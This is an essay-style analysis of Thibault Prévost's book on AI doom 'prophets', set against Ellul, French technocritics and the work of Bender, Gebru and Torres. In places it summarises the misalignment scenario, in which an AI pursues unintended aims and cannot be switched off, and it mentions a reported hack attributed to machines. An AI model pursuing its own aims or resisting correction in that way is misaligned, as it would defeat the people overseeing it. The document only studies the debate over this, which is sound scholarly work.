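# Thibault Prévost's "Les prophètes de l'IA" among French critics of technology and critics of AI hype

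## What Prévost argues in "Les prophètes de l'IA"

Thibault Prévost's *Les prophètes de l'IA* ("The Prophets of AI") is a French essay about the people who warn that artificial intelligence could end human civilisation. Lux Éditeur, a Montreal publisher, released it on 3 October 2024 with the subtitle "Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse" ("Why Silicon Valley sells us the apocalypse"). Prévost argues that the warnings are false and that they strengthen the people who issue them.

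Prévost is a freelance journalist who specialises in new technologies. He has written for French media for about ten years, according to Terouinard (2026), in *Book club : « Technologie du coup d'État » de Thibault Prévost*. He worked for *Slate* in the early 2010s and now writes a column for Arrêt sur images, a subscription media-criticism site. Terouinard calls him the site's "technocritique" columnist. *Technocritique* is the French name for a tradition that treats technologies as political choices that people can refuse, rather than as neutral progress. Jacques Ellul is one of its main figures.

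### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. It warned of dangers including propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, signed it. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

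On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who had just left Google.

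An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In the usual scenario for AI, developers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The system then pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Finally, people find that they can no longer correct it or switch it off. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it, work on each of these steps, both inside and outside AI companies.

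According to Lux's English summary of Prévost's book, the people who developed ChatGPT and similar software announced that their product could wipe everyone out and also called for a moratorium on research. This merges two events that involved mostly different people. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the sentence about extinction, which committed them to nothing, but not the letter asking them to pause. Some of the letter's signatories had money in AI, including Musk and Mostaque, but its scientific credibility came from university professors. The distinction matters for the book's thesis because a chief executive's non-binding statement of concern is much easier to read as self-promotion than a professor's demand that the chief executive halt work.

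### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The story of an AI apocalypse comes from the people who build AI and profit from it.
2. The systems they build cannot bring that apocalypse about.
3. The story brings its tellers money, authority and influence over regulation.
4. It hides the harm that AI and its owners are doing now to civil society and to people's freedoms.

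Prévost concludes that the public should treat the story as an instrument of power.

Lux's French presentation of Prévost's book describes the "prophets" who tell the story as mostly white men from the academic and business elites, with backgrounds at Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT. They are engineers, researchers, philosophers, company heads, investors and billionaires. Prévost calls them all "prophets", where others use "doomers" or "techno-oligarchs".

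This category is broad. In English, a "doomer" is someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and many doomers own no AI company and would like to see the companies closed. An oligarch is someone whose wealth gives them political power. The premise about profit readily fits Altman and Musk, but including Bengio, Russell or an Oxford philosopher who has never sold an AI product requires showing some other tie to the industry, such as funding, prestige or a shared ideology. Some such ties exist. For instance, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. To describe the ideological tie, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of beliefs that they say drives the pursuit of AGI.

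The boldest of the four claims is that AI cannot cause the catastrophe. Lux's English summary of Prévost's book states without qualification that the tool "cannot bring about the end of time", whatever its owners say. Prévost gave a reason of sorts in a 2024 interview with *Fisheye Immersive*, the magazine Terouinard writes for. He said AI is only a pseudoscientific screen in front of an ideological story.

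The charge of pseudoscience is that the prophets present a belief as a research finding. Even if that is right, it shows only that nobody has good grounds for predicting an AI catastrophe, not that one is impossible. To show that, Prévost has to refute one of the steps described above, for example by showing that AGI is out of reach or that people would always keep control of it. The French presentation criticizes the idea of an AI so intelligent that it becomes divine and can save or annihilate humanity. Some people in Silicon Valley do talk that way, but the argument from misalignment requires only a system that is very capable, has the wrong aims and is hard to stop. Someone who finds the religious language absurd still has to address that argument.

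Money is the first thing the story brings its tellers. According to Lux's presentation of Prévost's book, start-ups used to sell investors progress and the future, but now sell them "metamorphosis", the end of history and the imminence of the end times. Terouinard describes the tellers as people who announce the end of the world and raise funds straight afterwards.

Warning that AI could end the world is an unusual way to sell it, but the warning implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful and that whoever owns it stands to earn extraordinary sums. It also gives authority to the people who issue it, because if only a few people understand the danger, journalists and ministers have to consult them. According to the French presentation, hardly a week passes without a prophet delivering an "oracle" in the press. This authority brings influence over regulation. Critics of the industry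 often point to Altman, who proposed to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government license the most capable models. Such licences can burden newcomers more than a company that already has lawyers and a finished model.

This argument is part of the wider criticism of AI hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will do that exceed the evidence and benefit those who make them. Prévost needs both parts of that definition to count warnings of an AI apocalypse as hype. The warnings exceed the evidence if AI cannot cause an apocalypse, and they benefit those who make them if they bring in money and authority. On his account, predictions of doom are a kind of advertising, like the promises of cured diseases and universal abundance that they seem to contradict.

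The remaining premise is that the story hides a real threat to civil society and to freedoms. Lux's two presentations both describe this threat but differ on what it is. In the French text, it is the prophets themselves, with their mixture of authoritarianism and "ultracapitalism", while in the English summary of Prévost's book, it is the tool they want to keep under their control. The two versions are compatible if AI is dangerous because of who commands it. A system with no aims of its own can still help an employer watch staff or a government sort its citizens. Prévost can therefore deny that AI will escape human control and still call it dangerous, because his worry is that a small number of people have too much control over it.

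Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms is a separate question, which can only be settled by looking at how newspapers, legislators and funders have divided their time. Contrasting a false danger with a true one does not settle it, since people can worry about both.

How much follows from this argument depends on what "instrument of power" means. If it means only that powerful people use the story to their advantage, it is enough to show that the people telling it profit from AI and that the story helps them. The story could still be true, just as an insurer who sells more policies by warning of floods may be right about the floods. If the phrase means that the story is nothing but an instrument, so that the public can safely ignore the warning, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that AI cannot do what the prophets say. Evidence about their motives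 and profits is no substitute for that premise.

### Sellers or believers

The book's title and subtitle imply different accusations, which call for different evidence. People who sell the apocalypse, as in the subtitle, knowingly use a message that works and would drop it if it stopped working. Their private conduct should therefore depart from their public message, and the message should change with their financial interests. The prophets of the title, unless they are frauds, believe what they preach. They should have held the view before it was profitable, and should sometimes act on it against their own interests.

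Most of the language in Lux's presentations of Prévost's book suggests that the prophets are acting out of calculation. In the French text, they want the public to believe in their omnipotence so that they can better impose their power. The English summary calls them "child kings" who are "playing messiah", which is different from believing they are messiahs. The word "prophets" appears in quotation marks, as a label chosen for the book.

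There is also evidence for the other reading, that the prophets believe what they say. The French presentation opens by describing Silicon Valley as long fertile ground for eccentric spiritualities, and it calls the prophets a congregation. Prévost's remark about the screen in front of an ideological story fits both readings. A screen suggests an intent to conceal, but on his account it conceals an ideology, and people commonly believe their ideologies. The deception alleged in the French text concerns the prophets' own omnipotence, so they could sincerely fear AI and still exaggerate how much depends on them.

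Prévost seems to see the prophets as both calculating and sincere, with more emphasis on calculation. The two views are compatible, because a group this varied can contain both cynics and believers, and a single person can come to believe whatever brings in investment. But if the prophets are sincere, "selling" describes the effect of their words rather than their purpose, and Prévost is no longer accusing them of dishonesty but of error, or of self-interest they do not notice in themselves.

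### Reception and the columns of 2026

Hubert Guillaud, a French journalist who writes about the social effects of automated systems, reviewed the book in *Dans les algorithmes* on 8 November 2024. Framablog, the blog of the free-software association Framasoft, republished the review. Readers of both already distrust the large technology companies, so the coverage has little bearing on whether the book's argument would persuade someone who works on AI safety.

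Prévost was no less critical two years later. His column at Arrêt sur images is called "Clic gauche" ("left click"), a pun on the political left. In August 2026, Prévost (2026), in *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* ("Everyone hates the algorithm"), welcomed the protests against AI, data centres and what he calls Silicon Valley's deadly project. He wrote that the movement had "at last" become mainstream in the global South and now in the West, and urged the left to take up the technocritical cause before the French presidential election.

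The column applies the book's conclusion to practice. If the prophecy is an instrument of power, the natural response is political opposition. A movement that blocked data centres would also slow the training of large models, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for. They feared that AI might become uncontrollable, whereas Prévost's allies object to who controls it and how it harms the people who live with it.

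In September, Prévost (2026) called a week of press coverage a journalistic failure and a media panic, "to the great pleasure of the industry", in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"). He wrote that the panic was set off by a computer hack attributed to a "civilisation" of machines, an apocalyptic prophecy from a "whistleblower" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates of the probability of extinction. The quotation marks around "civilisation" and "whistleblower" are his.

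In Prévost's account, the industry gains even when the warning comes from someone who presents himself as exposing it. This fits poorly with the premise that the story comes from people who profit from it. Whistleblowers normally suffer for speaking out, so to treat one as part of the sales effort, Prévost has to rely on the effect of the warning, whatever its source.

His second book, *Technologie du coup d'État*, came out in 2026 in the same Lux series, "Futur proche" ("near future"). It follows the young engineers who took hold of the US federal government's data under Donald Trump. Terouinard describes the change as one from the prophets of the apocalypse to the engineers of the administration, with fewer predictions and more code.

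## How the book relates to Ellul and French technocritique

The word *technocritique* began as the name of a book series, "Techno-critique", which Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer turned philosopher, edited for the Paris publisher Seuil in the mid-1970s. Its authors included Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born critic of industrial medicine and schooling. The historian François Jarrige made the word more widely known with *Technocritiques* (2014), a history of opposition to machines from the textile workers of the early nineteenth century to today's campaigns against biotechnology. Jarrige argued that most of these opponents objected to particular machines that took away their trade or their say over their work, rather than to machines in general, and that they regarded the choice of machine as political.

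Prévost belongs to this tradition in that he treats AI as something people may refuse. But most of his book concerns the stories people tell about AI, and on these the obvious comparison is with Jacques Ellul.

### Ellul's technique

Ellul (1912–1994) was a sociologist and Protestant theologian. *Société technicienne*, Audrey Vandenbroeck's comparison of Ellul with the theologian Paul Tillich, credits Ellul with 58 books, including three major works on technology. He wrote the first of the three, *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique, or the Stake of the Century"), around 1950 and had trouble finding a publisher before it came out in 1954. Its English title is *The Technological Society*.

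Ellul defined *technique* as "the search for the most effective means, in every domain", so the term covers far more than machines. An assembly line is technique, and so is a filing system, an advertising campaign or a training plan for athletes. In each case, people chose the method because it was the most efficient one available.

Ellul claimed that technique grows by itself, which he called self-augmentation. A new method solves one problem but causes others, which people then seek new methods to solve. Cars cause traffic jams, which lead to traffic engineering, which makes room for more cars. People invent each piece, but nobody decides that the whole should grow. In *Le système technicien* ("The Technological System", 1977), Ellul said that technology moves independently through this process, not through an "uprising of the robots".

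He also claimed that technique is autonomous, meaning that moral and political choices no longer direct it. Once a more efficient method exists, people use it "without distinction of good and evil", which Ellul called the principal law of the age. He did not credit technique with a will. Gabriel Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, an essay that applies Ellul to AI, compares this kind of autonomy to that of a moving train, which is hard to stop or steer. Ellul also thought people could not keep the good effects of a technique and discard the bad, since both come from the same process. Vandenbroeck explains that this is why he considered "good use" of technology an illusion.

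In *Les nouveaux possédés* ("The New Possessed", 1973), a book about religion, Ellul argues that technique strips nature and the old faiths of their mystery, but people cannot live without something sacred, so they transfer their sense of the sacred to technique itself, which becomes "the god that saves". In *Le bluff technologique* ("The Technological Bluff", 1988), he turned to the way people talk about technology. The bluff is a discourse that credits techniques with endless feats, ignores their drawbacks and presents them as the only answer to every problem. Ellul accepted that the techniques work, but objected that the claims made for them far exceed what they deliver and lead people to give up their power to decide.

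### Where Ellul and Prévost differ

Prévost describes a religion in Silicon Valley, a sect with named leaders. Ellul would have recognised the religion but seen it far beyond Silicon Valley. In his view, almost everyone in a modern society holds technique sacred, including people who have never heard of AGI but cannot imagine doing without their phones. If he is right, discrediting the sect's leaders would leave most of that faith intact.

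Ellul and Prévost are closer on the bluff, even though Ellul wrote mainly about promises and Prévost writes about threats. In a passage of *Le système technicien* that Azaïs quotes, Ellul observed that frightening fiction about machines can reassure people about real technology, which they accept and take refuge in because it is nothing like the fiction. This is a version of Prévost's premise that talk of apocalypse hides present harm, with the large difference that Ellul's version doesn't require anyone to plan the effect.

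Ellul thought it useless to rail against capitalism: "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." Prévost blames the few people who control AI, whereas Ellul thought nobody had enough control over technique. On control, Ellul is closer to the people Prévost attacks. The 2023 pause letter described an "out-of-control race" whose products not even their creators could reliably control, and Ellul had been writing about technical competition that nobody steered since the 1950s. Vandenbroeck opens with that letter and remarks that Ellul and Tillich could no doubt have predicted that nothing would come of it.

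Both diagnoses can explain the letter's failure. On Ellul's view, the laboratories could not stop because any that paused would have fallen behind the others. Prévost can answer that the laboratories have owners, who could have agreed to stop but preferred to make money. Considering a case without owners would help to decide between the two explanations.

Suppose the French state built a language model, ran it in public data centres and gave it to job centres to help staff advise unemployed people. An elected board, with seats for staff and claimants, would decide what the system may do and could withdraw it. Nobody would sell it or promise investors a superintelligence.

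Most of Prévost's case would no longer apply, because no one could make a fortune from the prophecy or build private authority on it. He could still object to the electricity use, and he would have good reason to ask how secure the board was, since his second book is about engineers who took hold of data that already belonged to a government. These objections concern particular failings, and a well-designed public system could in principle meet them.

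The Ellul of 1954, who wrote that "no technique is possible with a free man", would still object. The board would judge the system by the number of cases it handles, and an adviser who spends an hour listening to someone would start to look slow. Claimants would learn to describe themselves in terms the system can process. The board could vote to withdraw the system, but it would have to defend longer queues, and Ellul expected the more efficient option to prevail.

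Ellul's later work complicates this answer. In *Changer de révolution* ("Changing Revolutions", 1982), he saw the socialist struggle as the one revolution that would seize the positive potential of modern techniques, rather than power, and direct it solely towards human liberation. Vandenbroeck quotes the passage in a note on Ellul's politics, which were otherwise close to anarchism. By 1982, Ellul might have accepted the job-centre system if the board used the time saved to free people from drudgery, and if it could choose the slower method and keep to it. He was therefore closer to Prévost in 1982 than in 1954, though he still asked for much more than a change of owner.

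### A resemblance, and some closer relatives

Lux's presentations of Prévost's book do not mention Ellul. As a columnist on technocritique, Prévost has very probably heard of him, but that does not show that Ellul influenced the book. Without a citation, the link can only be called a resemblance.

Prévost's publisher, Lux, does not link him to Ellul either. The French editions of Ellul that Vandenbroeck lists come from Economica, Seuil, Fayard, Hachette and Le Cherche midi. Lux is a radical-left publisher with a strong interest in who owns technology. In 2014 it published *Démocratie.com*, a translation of the film-maker Astra Taylor's argument that the internet concentrated wealth and attention in a few companies when it was supposed to spread them. In 2016 it published the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's study of the hacker movement Anonymous. Both of Prévost's books appear in "Futur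 proche", Lux's series of essays on current politics and society. Lux's list suits an attack on oligarchs better than a theory like Ellul's, in which ownership hardly matters.

Some French critics of technology are closer to Prévost than Ellul is. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s denounced "nucléocrates", the officials and engineers who were imposing reactors on the country. In 1976, protesters camping near the site of the Superphénix reactor demanded a democratic debate on the project, and several hundred riot police broke up the protest. In a 1980 lecture, the philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem argued that comparing brains to computers had turned from a research tool into propaganda that hid the people making decisions behind an anonymous machine. Prévost makes nearly the same argument forty-four years later. A 2025 essay in La Vie des idées expresses a milder form of this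 suspicion. It sets aside the question of whether machines will think and focuses on what automated text does to minds and societies.

### Disagreements within the tradition

Dupuy, who gave technocritique its name, is the most awkward member of the tradition for Prévost. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he set out what he calls enlightened doomsaying. He argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it, because it seems impossible until it happens and inevitable only afterwards. More information does not solve this problem, so he proposes that people treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and act on that conviction to prevent it.

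The obvious difficulty with the proposal is that a catastrophe people prevent was never part of the future. Dupuy knows this and tries to leave just enough uncertainty for action to make sense. Whether or not he succeeds, he treats the prophet of doom as someone who may be doing a public service and who hopes to be wrong. Neither an apocalyptic tone nor the figure of the prophet is therefore evidence of fraud, though this does not vindicate the warnings about AI, since Dupuy's method needs a catastrophe that people have good reason to expect. His approach also offers a way to tell prophets apart by what they do to avert the catastrophe they predict, which reflects badly on a chief executive who announces a risk of extinction and keeps building AI.

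Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble collective hostile to industrial technology, rejects both AI's prophets and public ownership of the technology. Its *Intelligence artificielle & technofascisme*, from October 2023, replies to an article in *Le Monde* about the far right's enthusiasm for AI. The collective mocks the idea that AI is neutral, good in the hands of the left and bad in the hands of the right. It wants to add a second political divide, between technologists and ecologists, to the old one between right and left. The text ends with a call to break the machines, which would include the job-centre system no matter who sat on its board.

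The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre has also published a direct attack on extinction warnings, *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* (December 2025), by Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school. He does not expect computers to seize power. He thinks people will willingly give up their judgement, as drivers already do when they follow a GPS without looking at the road signs. He argues that those who shout about a machine Armageddon make everything short of it look harmless or even desirable. He also considers petitions for a moratorium a diversion, because a delay of one year or ten solves none of the problems.

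This is a harsher form of Prévost's argument about distraction, and it has two weaknesses. Mulet-Marquis compares the AI business with tobacco and opioid companies, but those companies hid or denied the danger of what they sold. An industry following their example would call its product safe. To keep the analogy, he has to claim that the widely publicized danger conceals less publicized ones, which is the point in dispute. He also demands a halt to some research on viruses, arguing that a single laboratory accident could be a planetary disaster. AI safety researchers reason about their own field in much the same way, and he does not explain why this reasoning is sound for viruses but manipulative for AI.

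Azaïs also attacks AI as such, but he is more careful about motive. He grants that the extinction warnings are partly marketing but thinks it is a mistake to reduce them to that. They need not be cynical, he argues, pointing to Hinton's resignation from Google. Whether the fear is sincere, self-interested or a real expectation matters little to him, because in every case it rests on making technology sacred. He also argues that the myth of a future machine escaping control lets people overlook the technological system, which he, following Ellul, thinks is already out of control. Meanwhile, in his view, AI trains people to behave like machines.

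This version of the critique is stronger than Prévost's because it does not depend on anyone's motives. If every signatory of the 2023 statements were proven sincere, that would weaken the claim that Silicon Valley is *selling* the apocalypse, but it would not affect Azaïs's argument. Azaïs is less convincing on the danger itself. He argues that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, since a technique is a means to somebody's result. That may be true by definition, but it gives no reason to think that such a system could not be built or would be harmless.

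Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, two French journalists, are the closest to Prévost. Their book *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025) examines the politics of the men who own the technology, which they call techno-fascism. OpenAgenda's event notice, *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"*, summarizes their use of the word as a set of techniques of government more than a single doctrine, in which algorithms and chatbots replace a hollowed-out state. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview about the book, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) offer two readings of the apocalyptic language. In one, the owners are truly anxious, and the end of the world they announce is often the end of their own. In the other, which its speaker calls more Marxist, ideology hides the owners' interests, and the investor Peter Thiel's biblical references distract from his interest in companies such as Palantir, which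 sells surveillance software throughout the US government.

Prévost wavers in the same way between treating his subjects as believers and treating them as salesmen. Thiel is a difficult case for both books. In lectures he gave in 2025, he suggested that a modern Antichrist would win power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI. He uses the apocalypse to attack those who warn of extinction. Two rich men who talk about the end of the world can want opposite things from regulators, so the vocabulary alone does not show that they are running the same campaign. Jean-Louis Missika, one of the interviewers, raised a related objection that Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that most other company heads backed Trump out of pragmatism.

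By the autumn of 2026, the argument that bosses profit from fear had reached the trade-union press. Clément Pouré's *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) ("Why AI is not going to kill us all within ten years") appeared in NVO, the magazine of the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations. According to its summary, belief in a lethal AI lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation, and research has tirelessly refuted that belief. The first claim is Prévost's thesis almost unchanged, but the second is wrong as it stands, because researchers disagree sharply about the risk and some of the most eminent among them are issuing the warnings. The article shows how widely the argument has spread but adds little support for it.

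### Régnauld's criticism from within

Irénée Régnauld, a French researcher and essayist, belongs to this milieu and criticizes it in *La sommation technologique* ("The Technological Summons"), published by La Fabrique in May 2026. He wants the left to offer an alternative to both total refusal, which usually fails, and resigned acceptance.

One of Régnauld's targets is functionalist critique, which attacks a technology for not working. He takes the term from the journalist Philippe Vion-Dury, who contrasted it in 2016 with normative critique, based on ideas of justice, autonomy and the good life. Régnauld considers part of the functionalist critique already untenable because the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI and language models are changing the pace and content of many jobs. He expects these habits to survive even if the financial bubble bursts. He thinks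 critics who still treat AI as a passing fad overlook the power it already has over people's lives.

This applies only partly to Prévost. When he calls AI a pseudoscientific screen, he is close to functionalist critique, and the phrase will persuade users less as the systems become more useful. His charge that AI concentrates power is normative and becomes stronger if the systems work well. His claim that AI cannot cause a catastrophe falls between the two. Wide adoption does not refute it, since a system may be useful at work and still be unable to end civilisation, but it does make it harder for him to base the claim on a general impression that AI is a sham.

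Régnauld also criticises those who offer a halt or a moratorium as the only solution without challenging the capitalist order that programs and finances AI. This criticism fits the pause letter but not Prévost, who attacks that order on almost every occasion. Régnauld's warning about local campaigns against data centres applies more to Prévost. He welcomes these campaigns, of which one French group counted about fifteen in December 2025, but considers them insufficient unless they also challenge the decisions that make the data centres necessary. The Shift Project, a French energy think tank, estimates that European data centres used about 97 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and could use between 290 and 369 by 2035. In his August column, Prévost supports the protests but does not say what a left-wing government should build, buy or forbid.

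The argument in Régnauld's book that applies most strongly to Prévost is that constantly denouncing American technology lets the French believe the problem comes from elsewhere. Régnauld points to Emmanuel Macron's announcement in February 2025 of €109 billion, mostly private money, for data centres in France, to ministers who present AI as a way of simplifying public services, and to French police who use facial recognition illegally. None of this depended on American AI prophets. The villains in both of Prévost's books are American, and a reader could finish them without suspecting that a French prefect or budget minister with no opinion about the end of the world might want the same machines.

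Régnauld proposes democratic control over the design of technology. Some uses would shrink or disappear, and citizens would deliberate openly about what the rest are for. He would work through unions and public services, establish a right not to digitise, and bring infrastructure under social ownership with democratic oversight. He could therefore accept the job-centre system if the people it affects had helped decide whether to build it.

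## How the book compares with Bender, Gebru and Torres

Prévost's closest English-language counterparts are Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres used to belong to the movements they now attack.

The work of Bender, Gebru and Torres contains three claims: that language models do not understand language and companies oversell them, that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harm, and that the pursuit of AGI rests on an ideology with roots in eugenics. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. Prévost shares the claims about overselling and distraction, and part of the claim about ideology. Most of their texts predate his book, so he may have drawn on them, though agreement alone does not show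 that he did. *The AI Con*, which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, came out the year after his.

### Language without meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities "but without any reference to meaning". They called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru.

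They start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A model's training data contain only forms, so they concluded that it has no access to meaning, however much text it processes. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated the point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But when the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

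A model that understands nothing can still seem to understand, because people make sense of a text by picturing its author and working out what that author wants to convey. They do this automatically, even when there is no author. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the effect back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn its users' statements into questions. To the dismay of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

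Some of the harms described in the 2021 paper come from misplaced trust in fluent text. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Other harms come from the training data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. These harms do not depend on the theory of meaning, because a model that understood every word could still pick up the prejudices of the people who wrote them.

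In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the charge from language models to the whole industry. The title of Lamoureux's enthusiastic review, *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist", 2026), summarises their thesis. On this view, the term is a label for an assortment of algorithms, used to create hype and attract venture capital. Bender makes the same case in her encyclopedia article. She argues that applying the label to chess programs, protein-structure software, face recognition and chatbots suggests that one flexible intelligence lies behind them all, when they are separate systems, each built for its own purpose. In remarks reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

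Prévost takes much the same view when he describes AI as a pseudoscientific screen and assumes that talk of the apocalypse helps start-ups raise funds.

### Extinction as a distraction

The March 2023 letter calling for an AI pause cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence, and the paper's four authors objected within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said that the harms of so-called AI are already happening and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they complained, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals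 and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

One argument is that the time legislators spend on imaginary minds leaves them less time for underpaid data workers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said that the letter's story about AI benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Experiments could test whether attention to one issue reduces attention to the other.

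The other argument is that people who come to see AI as something that acts by itself may stop asking who is responsible for deploying it. Bender gives the example of Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, with the aim of preventing corruption. Bender argues that if the decisions need judgement, elected officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them.

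The argument about responsibility is the better of the two because it would hold even if the public had attention to spare, but it only partly fits the extinction warnings. When the signatories of a letter ask named kinds of laboratory to stop work, and governments to make them stop, readers can see quite clearly who is responsible.

Prévost makes the same argument about attention when he starts from the premise that the story hides a real threat. He also shares the four authors' suspicion that a warning can be a form of promotion. According to Fortune, Bender said the letter fed the hype about AI even as it claimed to point out the dangers. In their statement, the four distinguished among the signatories, which Prévost does not do with his single category of "prophets". They were not surprised to see such a letter from an organisation that holds the longtermist view that improving the far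 future is a key moral priority, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it.

### An ideology with a eugenic past

Gebru and Torres set out the third claim in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym covers longtermism and six other movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds through technology. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with the evidence available.

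The paper traces these movements back to the early eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Torres told the journalist Tom Midlane in a July 2025 interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that transhumanism was "eugenics on steroids" and that the other movements grew out of it. Gebru and Torres argue that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. One of Torres's examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than others, in a list of existential risks. Gebru and Torres also say that people in the movement build systems that harm marginalised groups,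 and talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols, and give up on building a machine that supposedly knows everything. This is partly an engineering argument, because it is hard to test a system thoroughly if nobody has specified what it is for. A reader could accept it without holding any view on eugenics.

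Prévost agrees that an ideology drives these people, and his "congregation" of mostly white men from elite universities resembles the group that Gebru and Torres describe. But none of his four premises depends on where the ideology came from.

The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in 2024 in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will determine much of the future, but objects that Torres treats people who share these assumptions as if they shared a programme. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle, although Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, and Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Brennan compares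 the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who both accept elections and free speech and disagree about nearly everything else.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh were harsher in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), where they called the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They also objected that it leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism, to which Hughes, a transhumanist, belongs.

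There is also the logical objection that a bad origin does not refute a claim. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation, which epidemiologists still use. If a eugenicist had been the first to warn that a capable machine might be hard to switch off, critics would still have to answer the warning.

Torres has a partial reply on the question of unity, which is that the believers' power matters more than their number. Midlane's interview includes a list of the powerful: Altman, Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on existential risk. Torres also presents salvation and extinction as two possible outcomes of one story, in which a superintelligence either brings utopia or escapes control. On that view, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are rivals who share the same faith. On the question of origin, Gebru and Torres can answer that they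 are describing attitudes people hold today. That would be a good reason to distrust the movement's plans for other people, but it would not show whether AGI is dangerous.

Brennan considers that factual question the real disagreement. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, others won't, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This goes slightly too far. If the risk is one in ten, the eight billion people now alive are reason enough to spend heavily on reducing it. But if the risk is one in a million, only an enormous future population could justify that spending, so longtermism matters a great deal.

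### Torres against the marketing argument

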